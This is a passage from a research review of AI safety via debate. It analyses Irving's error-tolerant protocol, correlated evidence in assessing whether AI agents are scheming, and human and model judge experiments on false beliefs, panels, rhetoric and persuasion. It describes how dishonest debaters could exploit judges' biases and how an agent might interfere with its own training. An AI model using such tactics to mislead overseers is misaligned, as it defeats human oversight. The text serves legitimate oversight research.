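For example, let μ cover 300 studies on caffeine, each equally likely to come up, and let ε be 1 per cent. Bob can then overrule three answers. If people agree with Alice that 200 of the studies support her, Bob would need to overrule 50 answers to remove her majority, so she wins. If people agree that only 151 support her, he can defeat her by overruling one.

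People's own mistakes can also count against Alice. People may get three studies wrong and Bob may overrule three more, so to be certain of winning with a true claim, she needs an argument that survives twice the permitted share of errors.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob can use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He could probably describe a tendency to trust any study from a famous university, but he might have no short way to describe thousands of unrelated mistakes. Irving thinks it may still be possible to prove something useful about such debaters, but he isn't confident.

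### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Whether this rule works depends heavily on the distribution μ. Irving considers two options. One is a natural distribution, which might consist of the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which consists of the leaf questions that trained debaters ask them.

People may well be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally receive without being right about 99 per cent of leaf questions, as the 40 per cent example shows. The induced distribution avoids this gap, and developers can find that distribution by running the trained debaters and recording their questions. But the record doesn't show how often people answer those questions correctly, and the limit on human error remains an assumption with either distribution.

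A broad distribution also gives Bob too much power. If μ now covers a million equally likely everyday questions, including the 300 about caffeine studies, and ε is still 1 per cent, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. He can reverse all 300 judgments about caffeine and still overrule 9,700 others, so Alice loses even if every study supports her.

Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on Irving's post. He replaced the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary box that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop, which no real program can do in every case. If the debate is about one program, and μ covers all possible programs equally, Bob can overrule every answer relevant to that program while using only a tiny part of his allowance. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

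Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob makes his choice after seeing the main question. Irving didn't address the analogy in his reply, but in the more detailed version of his protocol, the question comes before Bob's choice.

The objection seems right for broad distributions. Making Bob choose before he learns the topic would help, since he could no longer use his whole allowance on one argument. But if people answered no more than ε of all questions wrongly, a Bob with unlimited computing power could still mark all of those questions in advance. A real Bob would have to prepare for every topic that might come up.

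In the discussion of the safety case, Dai also worried that debates might lead people to questions unlike any they had considered before. People might give confused answers, need a lot of time for philosophical reasoning, or fall for an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. Irving broadly agreed, and he hopes to find protocols that report uncertainty when debates reach questions too different from those people usually get right. Such a protocol would be of little use, though, if the most important questions were all too different.

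Irving also suggested writing parts of a subject as code or formal proofs, so that debates would need fewer human judgments. Dai replied that formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good at first and later turned out to be flawed. Irving compared such solutions to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai answered that an AI that used Newtonian physics for every physics question could be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

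Irving answered that people can know the limits of a theory without having a better one. Physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested Newton's laws, and problems with the laws began to appear long before relativity and quantum theory replaced them. Debaters could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where people's judgment is reliable. This would limit what the AI could help with, and Irving accepted that the limit might be fatal in a contest against other AIs. The comparison with physics also understates the difficulty, because speed and size are easy to measure and there is no similar scale for how unfamiliar a question is to a human judge.

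### Using a saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write out his full set of questions, because there could be far too many. Irving would use a saved copy of Bob instead, which he calls Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob's current state. This copy is Cliff.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff which ones he would overrule. Cliff must not pick more than a share ε of them.
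4. Alice and Bob debate. If Cliff would overrule a question that comes up, Bob can set its answer.

The developer restores Cliff to his saved state before every question, so Cliff can't remember earlier questions or change his standards as the debate goes on. Alice and Bob both continue from the same saved state, so they should be able to predict what he will do. The third step uses no human answers because the developer checks only how often Cliff objects, not whether he is right to object.

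For this to work, Bob must work out in advance which human answers he would need to overrule, which could be extremely hard in a long debate. Irving suggests that one might build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but he doesn't know how. Different branches of an argument can rely on the same human answer, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance between them.

One of UK AISI's open problems is the related question of whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit a systematic human bias. In Steiner's example, a solution would let Bob, the estimator, refuse to predict how the judges react to tone.

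### How large to make ε

Dai also objected that nobody can measure ε on many of the questions where debate would be most useful, because those questions have no known right answers to check people's answers against.

Irving replied that developers could sometimes pay for better answers, for example from a team of experts with more time. He added that if they also know μ, they can compare these answers with the ordinary ones to estimate ε roughly. This should reveal mistakes that people make through haste or lack of knowledge, but it would miss any bias that the experts share. If both groups wrongly approve of the same safety scheme, the comparison shows no error.

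The other option is to set ε according to what the system can still do. Developers would choose a task, such as safety research, raise ε until the debates stopped making progress, and then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection possible without making the system useless. Irving admits it isn't a great option, but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. If people are wrong about 3 per cent of the questions and debates stop working when ε reaches 2 per cent, developers will settle on a value just under 2 per cent, which is too low, and they won't be able to tell from the procedure.

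*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) faces a similar difficulty with a protocol in which a person checks a single model's claims. Its guarantees allow for mistakes in carrying out the checks, but whoever applies the protocol has to supply two limits, one on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Putting a number on human error requires experiments.

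### Evidence that fails together

The problems described so far come from wrong answers to individual questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can also fail when every piece of evidence in it is sound within its limits. They consider an AI company that uses its current agents to study whether its next agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Someone has to combine the results into one overall probability.

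Suppose the agents produce ten papers with evidence that the next agent is safe, and each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in 10 million. If they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this theory is wrong, the chance is one in five. A judge could assess each paper perfectly and still be far too confident that the agent is safe, if they treat the papers as independent.

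Research papers can be related because the agents that write them share weights and training data, because their human reviewers share biases, or because the papers share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs isn't always enough. The relationships can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

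Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, aren't suited to such assessments. Debate typically breaks a claim into a logical argument whose parts combine in a clear way, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results that depend on each other in complicated ways. Some of the parts also remain matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts can disagree about these questions, yet the protocols assume that one person can answer them correctly.

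This criticism is a little too broad for prover-estimator debate, where Bob does say how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together. If Alice claims that at least one of the ten papers is sound, Bob can reduce her reward by giving the claim a lower probability. If he says that all ten would fail together, his estimate for the claim is 80 per cent. Each paper is still 80 per cent likely to be sound, so Alice can't increase her reward by asking a person to check one. The debate therefore avoids overconfidence. But Bob can say the same when the papers are independent, and then ten good papers support the claim no more than one would.

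To get credit for all ten papers, Alice would have to add a subclaim that they are independent, and someone would have to judge it. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can accurately say if they are independent. UK AISI asks whether debate or a similar method could settle such questions. Either would again lead to leaf questions for people to answer, and a judge who takes the shared theory for granted may not notice that all ten papers depend on it.

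## Whether debate corrects a judge's confident false belief

A judge who takes a false theory for granted may give it up after hearing a debater attack it. Whether the judge does so depends on how sure they were beforehand, how strong the attack is, and how fairly they weigh it.

### How much evidence it takes

Suppose expedited passports take two weeks, but the judge is 95 per cent sure they take two months, which is odds of 19 to 1. Bob, who is defending the truth, shows the judge a dated receipt from a recent traveller. If such a receipt is five times as likely to turn up when passports take two weeks as when they take two months, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the judge should divide the odds by five. This leaves 3.8 to 1, or 79 per cent, so the judge still sides with the falsehood. A judge who was only 70 per cent sure starts at about 2.3 to 1 and ends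 below even odds, so the same receipt changes that judge's verdict.

| Confidence in the falsehood | Evidence needed to change sides | After one receipt | After two unrelated receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | More than 2.3 to 1 | 32% | 9% |
| 95% | More than 19 to 1 | 79% | 43% |
| 99% | More than 99 to 1 | 95% | 80% |

Enough evidence will always correct the judge unless the judge is completely certain. But a debate has a fixed length, so Bob may not be able to present enough. If the reward depends only on who wins, he gets nothing for lowering the judge's confidence in the falsehood from 95 to 79 per cent. If it follows the judge's confidence, his reward rises from 0.05 to 0.21, but he would still get more by defending the falsehood. Training would therefore teach both debaters to answer "two months".

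Real judges often give less weight to evidence against their own view. Suppose that in each round Bob presents evidence worth 5 to 1 for the truth, and Alice presents evidence worth 3 to 1 for the falsehood. A judge who starts out 95 per cent sure of the falsehood and weighs both sides correctly changes sides after six rounds. But if the judge counts Alice's evidence in full and treats Bob's as worth only about 2.2 to 1, the square root of its true value, the judge is 99 per cent sure of the falsehood after six rounds. A longer debate makes this judge more confident in the falsehood, even though Bob's evidence is stronger in every round.

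Recchia and colleagues study two biases that could have this effect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and overlook signs that it isn't. Automation bias matters when judges know or can guess which answer is the AI's own, because people who evaluate a very capable system for a living may expect it to be right.

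In one study, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-4, which they were told was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Neither study was a debate, because nobody replied to anyone else's arguments. But they suggest that hearing the other side helps most when the judge would otherwise trust a wrong answer, and that letting judges do their own research does not reliably correct the mistake.

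### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers chose 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

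Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using sources the researchers supplied. The consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
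|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the larger difference for mainstream judges does not show that debate works better on people whose views are already sound. The difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5 per cent still had it at the end, compared with 60.9 per cent of sceptics.

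The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy. People sceptical of vaccines or masks in general were almost as likely as anyone else to judge a specific claim correctly, so comparing the groups doesn't show how debate affects people who are wrong about the claim itself. Rahman and colleagues' results by confidence, shown for the debates in the table below, are more useful for that. They don't report accuracy before debate, so that column is calculated from the other three.

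| Confidence before debate | Wrong judges who switched | Right judges who switched | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 61.5% | 11.8% | About 57% | 76.7% |
| 40 to 70 | 50.0% | 20.2% | About 56% | 66.7% |
| Above 70 | 33.3% | 13.1% | About 70% | 70.7% |

Debate corrected most of the mistaken judges who had little confidence in their answers, but only a third of those who were very confident. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. The most confident judges were hardly more accurate after the debate than before it, because nearly as many gave up a right answer as gave up a wrong one. Consultancy corrected 41.9 per cent of the most confident judges who were mistaken, slightly more than debate did, although the difference could easily be chance. Debate was better at protecting correct answers. Among confident judges who started with the right answer, 26.7 per cent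 gave it up after consultancy, twice the share that did so after debate.

Judges were still overconfident after debates, but their confidence was much less misleading than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Judges' confidence after debate was not very informative, since a judge who was right 70.1 per cent of the time and always stated 70 per cent confidence would score 0.21.

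### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions: supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of organs, controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image biological molecules, laboratory-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. The false statement always fitted a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a working quantum computer. No domain experts checked the statements, and some of those labelled true could be disputed, such as the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

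The study recorded 507 decisions from human judges across five experiments. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy session, so no earlier session could affect their decision. The researchers asked about judges' general beliefs beforehand and randomly removed some responses where needed to keep the numbers of judges with accurate and mistaken beliefs roughly equal. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. Each debater wrote three statements of up to 100 words.

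In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, one debater pointed out that Concorde began passenger service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

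The proportion of judges choosing the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant increase. After consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could be chance. Of the 92 people who judged debates, 19 moved from the false statement to the true one and four moved the other way. Consultancy changed more minds, but almost equally in both directions, with 16 of its 80 judges moving to the true statement and 18 moving away from it. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

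This is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but weaker evidence about how accurate judges are afterwards. With 92 judges, a result of 57.6 per cent is compatible with guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by nine points, and groups of this size would show a gap that large about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

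In two of the other experiments, people also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by less, 11 and 4 points. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Debate corrected 58 of the 167 judges who started out wrong (35 per cent) and misled 25 of the 157 who started out right (16 per cent).

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carries over to related questions. For example, after the debate about American policy, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This should be easier for a judge who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed. Among the 89 judges in this group, accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the original question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question after it, an increase that wasn't statistically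 significant. The researchers interpret the second figure as a sign of transfer because it is close to the 57.6 per cent for judges who answered the debated question itself. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment can't distinguish complete transfer from none.

Among people who had read a debate on the question they answered, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from about 61 to 75 per cent, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. A developer could apply this filter during training, but it would fail on any question where judges are confident and wrong, because it would keep their wrong verdicts. Judges who were less confident before the debate improved more, as in the COVID-19 study, but here the difference was only about four points and could have been due to chance.

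### How many mistaken judges training can tolerate

Training depends on whether the true answer wins more than half the time, as in the earlier example of two debaters choosing their answers. In the combined sample of 324, judges who started with an accurate general belief chose the true statement 65 per cent of the time before the debate and 70 per cent after it. Judges who started with a mistaken general belief went from 28 to 44 per cent. Debate helped the mistaken judges much more, but they still chose the false statement more than half the time. Carro and colleagues found the same in every format they tried, including groups that discussed the debate.

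If every judge in a training run held the mistaken belief, debaters would therefore learn to give the false answer. In a mixed group, judges who had not heard a debate would, at these rates, favour the truth on average only if fewer than about 40 per cent of them held the mistaken belief. After a debate, that limit would rise to about 77 per cent. This large difference is probably the strongest case for debate in these results, but it rests on small groups and on averages over ten topics, and the limit could be much lower on some of those topics.

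Judges with a mistaken general belief still chose the wrong statement 56 per cent of the time after hearing both sides. Irving's proposal in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* would not correct the judges' errors in these worst cases, because it assumes that people answer only a small fraction ε of questions wrongly.

The debaters in both studies were prompted, not trained to win, and in the experiments with human judges they didn't know what the judge believed. Trained debaters might find true evidence that better persuades a sceptical judge, but they might also exploit the judge's blind spots. They might learn to win through style, which is why *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives debaters deliberate rhetorical strategies. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance on assigned statements, not the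 claims on which judges do worst.

### Language models with a false belief

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, collecting more than 75,000 decisions. The models usually knew the facts already, so debate had little to add. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly below chance.

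The researchers gave each judge model a false belief by writing it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after debate, with results for the 92 people who judged debates alone for comparison.

| Judge | Accurate belief, before and after | Mistaken belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
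| People | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

After hearing the same kind of debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards their initial beliefs. This resembles the biased judge in the earlier calculation, who becomes surer of a falsehood by hearing both sides. The effect is hidden in Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy, which changed by only 1.5 points because its gains with an accurate belief nearly cancelled its losses with a mistaken one. Consultancy had the opposite effect on the same model, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent with an accurate belief and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent with a mistaken one, as if the model was deferring to its only adviser.

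A belief assigned in a system prompt differs from one a person has held for years. The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the results may reflect how each model balanced these instructions. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, which would explain why people benefited more than models that already had the facts. Neither explanation suggests that these models are good substitutes for people with false beliefs.

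Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These imitation judges were right after 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. The real people were right after 70.1 per cent, and GPT-4o without a profile after 69.8 per cent. But the profiles didn't bring the model's debate verdicts closer to those of the people it was imitating, with whom it agreed 66.1 per cent of the time with profiles and 67.9 per cent without. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and a model 78 per cent, they would agree on about 61 per cent of two-answer questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. An imitation judge can therefore be more accurate than the person it imitates but a poor predictor of which falsehoods that person would accept.

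### Panels of judges

If no single judge is reliable, a developer could use several. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that diverse juries could limit judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, judges with different backgrounds are less likely to share the error that a dishonest debater needs. If they do share it, a majority vote preserves the error, however large the jury.

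Majority voting amplifies whichever way the judges already lean. If seven judges vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 71 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, because the question touches a misconception they all share, the majority will be right only 29 per cent of the time.

Including judges with different beliefs can make a panel more likely to be right than wrong. After a debate, judges with a mistaken general belief were right about 44 per cent of the time, and those with an accurate belief about 70 per cent. If judges vote independently, a panel of three mistaken judges would reach the right verdict 41 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an accurate judge would raise this to 54 per cent, even though mistaken judges are still the majority, and replacing two would raise it to 68 per cent.

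Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had already read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. After the debate, it was right in 83.3 per cent of groups where most members had an accurate general belief and 41.7 per cent of groups where most had a mistaken one. Some of the groups with a mistaken majority must have included an accurate judge, so the simple calculation predicts a slightly better result for them. The shortfall could be chance, since there were only 36 of these groups. It could also arise because all three members read the same transcript, so one weak argument for the truth would affect them all.

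Giving more weight to confident judges raised the overall figure to 65.3 per cent, the best result for people in the study. Under this rule, a judge with a confidence of 95 outvotes two judges at 40. The improvement over simple voting was only two groups out of 72. UK AISI lists confidence weighting among its open research questions, along with pooling several people's ratings and letting them talk first. However, the rule gives confident judges the most influence even when they are wrong, and trained debaters would have a reason to make mistaken judges even more confident.

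Discussion with other people did not improve participants' accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The share of participants with the right answer went from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person discussed the debate with two language models instead, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, and confidence rose again. Both changes in accuracy were within the range of chance.

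The problem was clearer in panels of language models. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave two of them one general belief and the third the opposite. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, minority judges changed their answer 53.8 per cent of the time and majority judges 5.1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Most of the drop came from panels whose majority had started with the accurate belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

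When the panel didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the accurate belief gave up a correct answer in 25.8 per cent of cases, while a lone judge with the mistaken belief adopted one in 17.7 per cent. The reverse was true in panels of different models with different assigned demographic profiles, where the mistaken judge changed to a correct answer more often than the accurate judge abandoned one. Discussion raised accuracy in mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but slightly lowered it in panels of identical models. These results support the case for diverse panels, although the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different profiles.

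Increasing the panel from three models to seven did not reliably change accuracy. The researchers built the larger panels with four judges holding one belief and three the other, so the extra judges mostly reproduced the same split. A real jury chosen for its variety could have the same problem without anyone noticing, because its members might disagree about vaccines, politics and spaceflight and still share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave.

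## Whether rhetoric moves human verdicts away from the truth

Rhetoric here means anything in a debater's speeches that wins verdicts without bearing on which answer is true, such as a confident tone or an impressive vocabulary. It can sway even judges who start with no opinion on the question.

### Devices that both sides can use

A rhetorical device that works for a liar usually works for an honest debater too. Suppose the true answer wins 60 per cent of debates when neither side uses the device, and the device adds nine percentage points to the chances of whichever side uses it. The table shows how often the true answer wins.

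| | False side speaks plainly | False side uses the device |
|---|---|---|
| True side speaks plainly | 60% | 51% |
| True side uses the device | 69% | 60% |

Each debater gains nine points by using the device, whatever the other does, so both learn to use it in training. The true answer still wins 60 per cent of the time.

The two effects might not cancel, because a debater with little evidence may gain more from a substitute for evidence than a debater with plenty. If the device gives the false side 15 points and the true side three, the true answer wins 48 per cent of debates once both use it. Debaters who choose their own answers would then learn to give the false one.

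An opponent can stop a rhetorical device from misleading the judge. If Bob uses technical language to make a weak case look strong, Alice can restate it in plain words, and the judge may then trust Bob less than if he had spoken plainly. Once a device loses debaters more verdicts than it wins them, training teaches them to drop it. A useful experiment would therefore measure how much a device still helps a debater win after a capable opponent has answered it.

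### An early call for experiments on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers would have to test whether people judge debates well enough. They described debate as an amplifier. Debates could be unbiased if the judge sets a bias aside once someone points it out, but they could make a judge who readily accepts misleading evidence more biased than before. They proposed using people as the debaters because AI systems couldn't yet hold a real debate in ordinary language.

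Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest, rather than whether honest people usually win. Debaters picked at random may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying. An experiment might then find that honesty wins, even though a practised liar would beat an honest debater. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise and keeping those who win most, but accepted that a better dishonest strategy might still exist.

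Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with one expert lying. In one, even the layperson who sat through the debate believed the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell didn't treat these debates as data. They also didn't know which style of argument to require, since people might judge more accurately when statements are calm and factual, or when they are emotional.

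### Detective stories with known culprits

Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University tested the effect of rhetoric directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers allowed the debaters to interpret the evidence differently but told them not to invent any. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

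Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, making 68 debates. In each altered version, one side's argument and rebuttal targeted one of four biases: anchoring on early information, verbosity, overlooking fallacies, or deference to jargon. That side accused the culprit in half of the altered versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. The final analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the right side.

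The alterations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, with only about 75 judges for each. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that such rhetoric moves verdicts, but not of which kinds do. The interval is also calculated as if the verdicts were independent, although they all concern the same four stories.

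Judges picked the right side just over 51 per cent of the time in both the plain and the altered debates, so they did no better than guessing. The published figures imply that they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser had the altered speeches, and about 43 per cent when the other side did. In the second case, a debater who could choose sides would do better to accuse the innocent suspect. But this applies only while the opponent speaks plainly, and training would teach the device to both debaters. The study had no debates with altered speeches on both sides. The judges could barely tell who was guilty anyway, so the study also provides little evidence of how well rhetoric works against a strong case.

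The effect may depend on who speaks first. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect in 70.8 per cent of plain debates, 66.9 per cent of debates where the first speaker had the altered speeches, and 49.7 per cent where the second speaker had them. The 8.6-point shift is half the gap between the last two figures. Compared with the plain debates, the alterations seem to have helped only the second speaker, but only 72 people judged plain debates, so this could be chance.

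Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. They interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but they never changed the order within a story. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Swapping the speaking order within each story, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, would separate the two explanations.

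### An opponent who never replied

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was answering a plain argument that the judges never saw and could not point out the rhetorical device. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of unanswered rhetoric. The speeches that targeted verbosity also contained an extra supporting reason, which the opponent never disputed, so part of their effect may have come from content rather than style.

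The researchers also selected the debates for their effect, keeping an altered version only if at least one of six language models moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They rewrote the others until they passed. This probably makes the shift larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce. The objection is weaker for debate training, which also selects arguments that win verdicts and makes far more attempts.

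A more serious gap is that no judge read one side's case alone, so we can't tell how much the opposing speeches reduced the device's effect. The altered accusation moved verdicts by 8.6 points when judges also read those speeches. It might have moved them by the same amount without an opponent, but if it would have moved them by 20 points, the opponent removed more than half of the effect without being able to reply to the device. The paper's title says that biases compromise debate, but its results support only the narrower conclusion that reading an opponent's prepared case doesn't fully protect judges.

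Both studies of false beliefs compared debate with one-sided argument, and judges gained more accuracy from debate. Carro and colleagues told both debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic, and to answer each other's criticisms. This made their debates closer to the real game, but without a version that left out the rhetoric, nobody can tell how much it helped or hurt.

### Judges who noticed

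After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked people whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 who judged altered debates, 88 correctly named the altered side. Those 88 had chosen the altered side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have made people less likely to be swayed by it, or they may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

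Those 88 judges were also no more accurate than the rest, at 52 per cent against 51. The altered side was right in half of the debates, so judges who distrusted it rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones. An opponent who only warns the judge about rhetoric may therefore do little to make the verdict more accurate, because the judge still has to assess the argument without the rhetoric.

Eight of the judges who explained their verdict on an altered debate relied mainly on an inconsistency in someone's story. Two of them chose the altered side, compared with 119 of the other 188, or 63 per cent. Debate is supposed to encourage judges to look for contradictions. But a difference this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and the researchers compared eight kinds of reasoning, which makes a chance finding more likely. All eight judges had also read about the same story,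 the one that people found easiest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote, which would test on more people whether looking for contradictions helps.

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and those who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Keeping only confident verdicts would not have helped here, although it raised accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. People who said they were familiar with a bias were no better at resisting it.

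### Deferring to the system's own answer

Human judgement can go wrong without any deliberate rhetoric. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions from the model. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer from the model.

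Participants often grew more confident in wrong answers simply because they found nothing against them. The model's suggestions didn't help much. On questions the model had got wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

One argument for debate is that an opposing debater would have a reason to find the evidence that these participants missed. But if the judge knows which answer the system prefers, and the system is usually right, the debater defending that answer starts ahead of an equally skilled opponent. This advantage helps the judge on most questions, but it hurts when the system is wrong and the judge needs to catch the mistake. Recchia and colleagues say that judges should ideally not know which side the system favours. They didn't test debates with several rounds, so their results don't show how far an opponent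 would overcome this advantage.

Hiding the system's preference from the judge may not stop it from affecting the verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this advantage on subjective questions, so two copies of the same model can differ in persuasiveness because only one is defending what the model believes. The advantage would go to the answer the model believes, even if that answer is false. Training might remove the advantage, because it rewards the model for winning from either side.

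### Persuaders who outdo people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions.

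The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they present. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Experiments that use people as debaters, as Irving and Askell proposed, could therefore underestimate how much AI debaters can influence a judge, unless strict limits apply to both human and AI debaters.

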